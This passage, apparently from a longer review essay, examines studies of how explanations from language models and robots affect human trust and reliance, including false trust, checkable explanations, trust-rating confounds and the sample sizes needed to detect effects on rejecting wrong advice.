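*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) compared the kinds of text that people now see when they use a language model. The study used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the vocabulary but mostly couldn't solve the problems.

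Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and judged whether each was right. They didn't have to find the right answer themselves, so the study measures rejection more directly than a recovery rate does. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each correct judgement earned a bonus of 25 cents.

One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the reasoning trace, which is the text the model produces before it answers, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth group saw a justification of the answer that a second model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterward. The fifth saw arguments from DeepSeek V3 both for and against the answer.

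| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 | Not asked |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 | 83.0% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 | 64.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 | 56.5% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 | 72.4% |

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they read arguments for and against the answer, and the most when they read a one-sided justification. Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that only the two-sided version improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the full trace could tell them apart as well as those who read both sides, but accepted more answers of both kinds. People who read the summary also did better than those who saw only the answer,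 on both right and wrong answers.

The two-sided arguments therefore look better if acting on a wrong answer is dangerous, but the trace may be better if people lose more by rejecting good answers.

Even this comparison is uncertain, because chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 46.9% (45 of 96 answers accepted) and 54.2% (52 of 96) about three times in ten. The main results include no significance tests. No group judged much more than 60% of the answers correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

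The study's main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer and 40.9% for those who saw both sides. According to the paper's introduction, traces and justifications increased false trust compared with no explanation, but the published figures are lower, at 41.9% for traces and 43.9% for justifications. The justification led people to accept slightly more wrong answers but many more right ones.

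The helpfulness ratings are more worrying. Participants rated whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, and they rated the justification highest. But DeepSeek R1 had produced the answer, and DeepSeek V3 wrote the justification without any account of how R1 got there, so the justification had no connection with R1's reasoning.

People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful. They judged 56% of the answers correctly in the first case and 67% in the second. Most of the answers with an unhelpful trace were wrong, so a confusing trace may have served as a warning. A summary or a polished justification could remove that warning by making the reasoning easier to read.

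Explanations also mattered less to people who knew the material. Participants who recognised a problem and knew the answer judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly with no explanation. Among those who couldn't solve the problem, accuracy was 47% with no explanation, 51% with the justification and 57% to 59% with the other three formats. These subgroups are small, but the pattern makes sense because people who can solve a problem can check the AI's answer without help.

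One-sided reasons may also make people too willing to reject ideas. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which evaluators screened ideas using an AI's recommendations. When the AI gave written reasons, evaluators were especially likely to follow its recommendations to reject, and they turned down more ideas that an expert panel would have kept.

### Text that explains a chart

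Language models can also explain other explanations. Many tools explain a prediction with a chart, such as a heat map that marks the suspicious part of a circuit board, but people often find these charts hard to read. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven such charts with and without a text that GPT-5.6 Sol had generated from the picture and some background information.

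With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings rose for all seven charts, and the gains were largest among people who rarely used such tools. An earlier run with 63 people and an older model had similar results, so the effect on ratings seems fairly reliable.

Neither rating shows calibration, because participants didn't have to interpret the chart, predict what the model would do, find a mistake, or accept or reject predictions that were known to be right or wrong. Truss and colleagues recommend adding comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and measures of reliance, especially where the stakes are high.

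The text could also have raised trust without explaining anything. The researchers had asked the model to mention any accuracy improvements reported in the original studies. The circuit board text said that heat maps had helped inspectors detect 93% of defects instead of 82%, which gives even someone who can't read the heat map a reason to trust the system.

In the statistical analysis, the rise in perceived understanding accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust. But each person gave both ratings about the same page, one after the other, so a good general impression could have raised both. People spent only about 5% longer on the pages with text, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The text may have saved them time puzzling over the chart, or many of them may have skimmed the text.

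### Explanations that people can check

An explanation can't help people reject wrong answers if it looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong, like the scouting robot's two-sensor message. It can help if it includes a step that the reader can check. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The reader finds a mistake in the explanations for 20 of the 40 wrong answers, and wrongly thinks there is one in the explanations for three of the 60 right answers. If the reader rejects those 23 answers and accepts the rest, 77 of the 100 judgements are correct, compared with 60 for someone who accepts every answer.

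The 100 checks add 17 correct judgements, so checking is worthwhile if one correct judgement is worth more than the effort of about six checks. If smoother writing hides the mistakes and the reader finds only one in ten of them, 100 checks add only one correct judgement, and it becomes reasonable not to check at all. This fits what Vasconcelos and colleagues observed in the mazes, where people relied on the AI less blindly when checking was easier or a right answer was worth more.

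*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament in which teams of experienced players gave their own answer and then saw suggestions from two AI agents, each with an explanation and a confidence figure. One question asked for the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent used the right method but made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other correctly answered nitrogen with 87% confidence.

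Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the midpoint is 7, which is nitrogen. Anyone who knows those numbers can find the mistake in seconds, even though the confidence figures are higher for the wrong answer. The players had already chosen nitrogen, and they kept that answer.

Across the tournament's 420 bonus questions, players were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the explanation cited specific clues from the question. However, the features that attracted players to an explanation weren't always signs of a right answer. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question, while coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question were good signs that an answer was right. References to evidence in the question were among the best predictors of both players' choices and right answers.

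These are correlations, and easier questions may have led to better explanations. When players changed an answer, they cited an explanation as their reason only 4.4% of the time, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the AI agents. Gor and colleagues found that agreement could also mislead players. When one agent repeated the team's own wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other agent's right answer 64.5% of the time.

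The contrast between Cohen's two tasks may also be partly due to how easily readers can check the explanations. An LSAT reader can compare a sentence about an option with the argument on the page. For the visual puzzles, the reader has to count shapes again and test a rule across nine panels, which is close to solving the puzzle again. In the search-and-rescue studies, the false statements about agents that readers missed were even harder to check because the evidence was inside the agent.

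A teammate outside the building could check some of the reasons a scouting robot might give. If the robot says the café is safe because it is dark and empty, a teammate who can see a light in the window has good reason to put on the gear.

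## How much can these studies establish?

Whether a teammate can check a reason depends on what the explanation contains and when it arrives. Many of the studies differ in both, as well as in who wrote the text. For example, Dzindolet's students read a general text beforehand, while the scout gave a message at each building. These explanations differ in content, timing and authorship, so comparing their results can't show whether authorship matters.

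The classification by Cancro and colleagues allows 126 combinations of content, form, interactivity and timing, but it doesn't cover whether a person wrote the explanation or a system generated it. That makes sense for a teammate who receives only the message. But it also means that comparing hand-written and generated explanations is informative only if those four features stay the same.

Studies should also vary the agent's accuracy independently of its explanations, because an explanation that raises trust is helpful when the agent is accurate but harmful when it isn't. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, compared a language model that writes plans with a conventional planning program. Trust depended on whether the plans were correct, and adding explanations to the language model's plans made no significant difference to trust. That result is ambiguous,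 because trust might stay level if people ignored the explanations or if the explanations revealed the planner's limits.

| Study | Author | Content | Timing | Agent's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues, RoboLeader | Fixed | Varied | Fixed | Fixed |
| Wang and colleagues, scout in 2016 | Fixed | Varied | Fixed | Varied |
| Luebbers and colleagues, treasure hunt | Fixed | Same kind | Varied | Fixed |
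| *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* | Fixed | Varied | Fixed | Varied |
| Das and colleagues, robot failures | Varied | Nearly fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Ehsan and colleagues, Frogger | Varied | Varied with author | Fixed | No agent |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Varied | Varied with author | Fixed | No advice |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | Varied | Varied with author | Fixed | Fixed |

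None of these studies varied both the agent's accuracy and whether a person or a program wrote its explanations. They therefore can't show whether people follow an inaccurate agent more readily when a program writes its explanations.

The template and the language model in the 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues started from the same path, but their explanations differed in more than wording, because the language model also left facts out. People may have predicted better with the language model's explanations because of the wording or because they had fewer irrelevant facts to read.

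Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about such comparisons in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a later version of the LSAT and puzzle paper. They acknowledge that they can't attribute the opposite results on their two tasks to any single difference between the experiments.

### Who people think wrote it

People's beliefs about the author can matter as much as the author's actual identity. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), about 500 people judged arguments that carried different source labels. Trust averaged 3.69 when the label named a human, 2.93 when it named an AI and 2.83 in a control group. The pattern was the same among the 415 people who correctly identified the label they had seen.

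A text's actual author and the author readers believe wrote it can have opposite effects on how they rate it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes experiments in which people rated AI-written marketing and advocacy texts above human-written ones when they didn't know the source. However, they judged the same content more favourably when they thought a person had written it.

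RoboLeader's messages were hand-written, but they appeared on screen as the agent's own. A study that labels its hand-written text as an expert's and its generated text as an AI's changes both the actual author and the stated author at once. If the generated text is better but people discount anything labeled as AI, the two effects could cancel out and the study would find no difference.

### Different ratings for the same robot

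Another problem is that trust ratings partly measure how things went for the person giving them. A 2023 reanalysis by Gurney and colleagues used data from two versions of the scouting game. The researchers had scripted the robot's readings and recommendations, so people with the same version of the robot got different results only because they made different decisions.

The reanalysis predicted each person's rating of the robot with a linear model:

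rating = β₀ + β₁ × share of correct decisions + β₂ × share of verdicts followed + group effects + error

The group effects account for which robot and explanation each person had. β₁ is the predicted difference in rating between someone who got every decision right and someone who got every decision wrong, if both followed the robot equally often. Asterisks mark coefficients that differ significantly from zero.

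| Rating (1–7) | 2016 game: correct decisions | 2016 game: verdicts followed | 45 buildings: correct decisions | 45 buildings: verdicts followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.12 | 1.89 | 3.03* | −2.88* |
| Benevolence | 3.02* | −1.02 | 4.52* | −5.21* |
| Integrity | 1.91* | −0.25 | −0.71 | 1.13 |

The link with benevolence appears in both datasets, but the link with integrity appears only in the first. In the 2016 game, each additional correct decision out of 24 is associated with a benevolence rating about 0.13 points higher. The result for ability in the longer game is weak, because adding people's decisions to the model didn't significantly improve its fit (p = 0.079).

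Gurney and colleagues interpret the pattern as a bias, in which people may project their mood onto the robot or find it more comfortable to blame the robot than themselves. Those explanations are plausible, but the coefficients also suggest a more reasonable one. Someone who rejects a wrong verdict instead of following it makes one more correct decision and follows one fewer verdict. In the 45-building game, the model then predicts a benevolence rating about 0.22 points higher, which is (4.52 + 5.21)/45. Someone who follows a correct verdict instead of rejecting it adds one to both counts, and the predicted rating hardly changes.

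If the estimates are roughly right, ratings of the robot's benevolence depended mostly on whether people had followed its bad advice. Blaming an adviser for bad advice one took isn't irrational, but it makes the ratings an unreliable measure of the robot, which gave the same bad advice to people who ignored it. Alternatively, people who paid closer attention to the robot may have both made better decisions and liked it more. The researchers suggest an experiment that would hold everyone's performance equal and change only their mood.

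The 2016 data on ability are incomplete. Only 78 people answered all the ability questions, compared with 199 for benevolence and integrity. The model for ability also has two terms for the experimental groups instead of four, which suggests that some groups are missing. The trust ratings in the 2016 papers came from ability questions, so the reanalysis can't show how far people's own results affected those ratings.

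A rough calculation suggests that the effect is too small to explain the whole rise in trust. With the faulty robot, people who saw the confidence figure decided correctly 20 percentage points more often than people without an explanation, and followed the robot's verdicts about 10 points more often. With the ability coefficients from the longer game, these differences predict a rise of 0.20 × 3.03 − 0.10 × 2.88, or about 0.3 points. The actual difference was 1.84. The coefficients come from a different robot, but they would have to be several times larger to explain the whole difference.

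Questionnaires about trust in general have fared worse. The scale of general willingness to trust others predicted lower compliance in the 45-building game, but Gurney and colleagues report in their other 2023 paper that it didn't predict compliance in two earlier robot experiments. In all three studies, whether people followed the robot's first recommendation was a better predictor of compliance. The scale's designers made it for online shopping and checked it against what people said they would do rather than what they did.

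### Trusting whoever agrees with you

A pilot study of medical triage found that people's trust in an artificial decision-maker also depends on whether it agrees with them. For *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) recruited 263 people without medical training, 218 through Reddit and 45 through an online work platform. In each scenario, participants made a triage decision, such as whether to treat an injured child first. They then saw the decision-maker make the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case, and rated their trust in it.

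Some people saw the decision-maker's explanation automatically, some could open it with a button, and some got none. In the button group, people who saw the decision-maker agree with them had 1.87 times the odds of giving a higher trust rating compared with those who saw a disagreement (p = 0.02). If 40% of people gave at least a certain rating after a disagreement, about 55% would after an agreement. People who got no explanation had 0.64 times the button group's odds of giving a higher rating, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.10). Showing the explanation automatically made almost no difference compared with the button.

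Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations had the greatest effect on people who already agreed with the decision-maker, but the estimated effect was larger for people who disagreed. Having no explanation multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 0.64 after a disagreement and by about 0.90 after an agreement. The difference between those two figures wasn't significant, so the study provides no good evidence that the effect was larger in either case.

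The link between trust and agreement is a problem for any study of calibrated trust, because a person who is wrong will agree with an agent that makes the same mistake. The triage scenarios had no agreed right answer to check trust against. People's confidence in themselves also mattered in Cohen and colleagues' study of visual puzzles. When the AI's answer differed from their own, people switched to it 82% of the time if they had been least confident in their answer and 36% of the time if they had been most confident. These effects don't depend on what the agent's explanation contains.

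### Ten minutes for a life

Most of the agents in these experiments were simulated, because researchers can't expose volunteers to real gunmen. Researchers also often planned the agents' errors, because they need to know which recommendations are wrong. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with agents in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* and found that most of the experiments used controlled scenarios that researchers had designed by hand. Raees and Papangelis found that about a third of the studies they reviewed didn't use a real AI system, and they warn that online workers doing low-stakes tasks may not behave as real users would.

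Stakes affect how seriously people take the task, and also whether an explanation can change their decisions. In the scouting game, a death might lose a player ten minutes, so a robot's 97% confidence that a building is safe can be a good reason to skip the gear. A soldier outside a real building might want the gear on even if the risk were one in ten thousand. The robot could not honestly report enough confidence to change that soldier's mind, so the explanation that worked so well in the game would save no time.

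The error rates are also artificial. In the LSAT study by Cohen and colleagues, the AI got four questions in ten wrong. At that rate, people who read the language model's explanations would correct 19 of the AI's wrong answers per 100 questions and reject about six of its right ones. If the AI got only five questions in 100 wrong and people behaved the same way, they would correct two wrong answers and reject ten right ones. Their accuracy would be about 87%, while the AI alone would score 95%. People would probably become less suspicious of such an accurate AI, but then they might also catch fewer of its errors.

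Participants differ from real users in other ways. Cohen and colleagues recruited science and engineering students through university mailing lists and required good English but didn't test it. A student who reads English as a second language may benefit more from a plainly worded explanation than a native speaker would. Zhang and colleagues caution that their 29 university students may not represent people in general.

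Many researchers generalise beyond the people they tested. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 papers that tested AI explanations on people. They found that 88% gave no reason for the number of participants, and 68% drew conclusions about people or users in general. Quantitative studies with broader conclusions did not tend to have larger samples. Papers that justified their sample size tended to have more participants.

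### When people keep working with the agent

Most sessions were also too short to show what happens once people are familiar with an agent. A teammate might learn which of the scout's messages to take seriously, or might stop reading them. The review by Wang, Wu and colleagues found little research on how teams with agents develop over time. Studies that considered the future usually measured whether people intended to use the system again.

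Trust takes time to recover after a disappointment, even within a game. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot teammate refused to give a player immediate help with a fire. Trust recovered better over time if the robot explained its refusal. The researchers caution that players could call the robot for only one specific task and had to use it for some fires, which isn't how a real fire crew would work.

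Studies with professionals are rarer. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who draw up nurses' rotas tried a prototype that explained its advice. One was sceptical at first because the system forecast more staff absences on a day in March without giving a reason, but felt more confident by the third attempt. Three participants worried about the consequences of acting on a wrong output, while another trusted the system completely. These interviews show what practitioners want to know, but growing confidence could mean either that users have learned when to trust the system or that they have become less careful.

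*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes several longer studies. In a field study by Kahr and colleagues, logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time even though they recognised its imperfections. The system's transparency and consistency seemed to matter, along with its performance. This is the most realistic of these findings, but it concerns how trust grew, not how often the professionals rejected bad advice.

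According to the same paper, AI support can improve people's performance while making them worse at judging their own accuracy. Nobody knows how months of such support affect people's own judgement, and short experiments can't detect this. For example, a teammate who has relied on the scout's explanations for a year may be less able to notice the light in the window.

### Same facts, different writer

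A better experiment would separate the effect of who wrote an explanation from the effect of what it says. In the scouting game, researchers could take a short list of facts about each building from the robot's model, such as its verdict, three sensor readings and confidence. A person and a language model would each turn the list into two sentences without knowing whether the verdict was right. This would avoid the problem with the LSAT explanations, where researchers wrote reasons for answers they knew were wrong. Independent readers would check that both texts contained all the facts and nothing else.

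Several people should write the texts, because a single writer may be unusually good or bad. Every message should be about the same length and appear at the door, presented as the robot's report. Researchers interested in labels could add groups that read the same texts but are told that someone or something else wrote them.

Choosing the facts is a large part of explaining well, so a second version of the experiment would give both authors all the robot's facts and let them choose which to use. If the texts worked equally well in the first version but not in the second, the difference would come from the choice of facts rather than the wording.

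Each participant would receive both right and wrong verdicts. Some wrong verdicts should come with a clue, such as a microphone reading that conflicts with the camera, so that a clear explanation can help people catch the error. The rest should come with no clue, as when the gunman stays quiet. A clear explanation can't help people catch those errors, so if they follow more of these verdicts with one author's text than with another's, that text is producing over-trust.

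One more group would get only the verdict. Another would search the town without the robot, which would show how often people choose correctly by themselves. Asking everyone for a first choice before the verdict would give similar information, but it might change the result, as the order of answers did for Dzindolet's students.

In the experiment, researchers would test participants' understanding by showing them new sensor readings and asking what the robot will recommend. They would also record the agreement rate and the recovery rate. A trust questionnaire could come at the end, mainly to check whether participants' answers match their behaviour.

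The important result is whether an explanation's author, human or machine, affects people's responses to right and wrong verdicts differently. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) analyses responses to right and wrong advice separately, in an experiment on AI advice that draws on several kinds of input. Explanations significantly increased the share of right advice that people followed, from 69.9% to 74.6%. People corrected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that wasn't significant.

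The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because the effect of explanations on following advice didn't differ significantly between right and wrong advice (p = 0.387). The results are also compatible with explanations reducing how often people followed wrong advice to about 32% or increasing it to about 44%.

### How many wrong verdicts?

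Most of the studies were too small to find a realistic difference in recovery rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent judgements of wrong advice. For rates of 36% and 47%, close to those for the expert and generated LSAT explanations, that is 7.85 × 0.4795 / 0.0121, or about 310. Cohen and colleagues had 80 per group and didn't calculate the required number beforehand. Even if all 80 had been independent, a study of that size would detect such a difference only about three times in ten.

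The judgements weren't independent, because each person judged four wrong answers and some people are more sceptical than others. If each person gives *m* judgements and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. The table assumes ρ = 0.2.

| Wrong verdicts per person | Judgements per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311 | 311 |
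| 4 | 498 | 125 |
| 10 | 871 | 88 |
| 20 | 1,493 | 75 |

Longer sessions therefore help, but with diminishing returns. Each group would still need more than 60 people, however many verdicts each person judged. If everyone read both authors' texts, for different buildings, the study would need fewer people because each person's general scepticism would affect both texts alike.

Differences in agreement can be much easier to detect. By the same formula, detecting the difference between the agreement rates of 68% and 89% in the LSAT study takes fewer than 60 judgements per group, and participants usually judge more right answers than wrong ones. Small studies are therefore more likely to show that an explanation makes people accept good advice than to show how it affects their handling of bad advice.

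The most likely result of the proposed experiment may be that the explanation's author makes little difference, and showing that takes even more data. If researchers treated gaps in recovery below five percentage points as too small to matter, they would need roughly 1,700 independent judgements per group to rule out a larger gap, assuming the true gap was zero.

This is also why researchers plan so many errors. Suppose a group needs about 500 judgements of wrong verdicts to tell 36% from 47%, and each person judges four. The group then needs about 125 people. If the robot is wrong a third of the time, each person has to search 12 buildings to see four wrong verdicts. If it is wrong one time in 20, each has to search 80, and the group has to make about 10,000 decisions.
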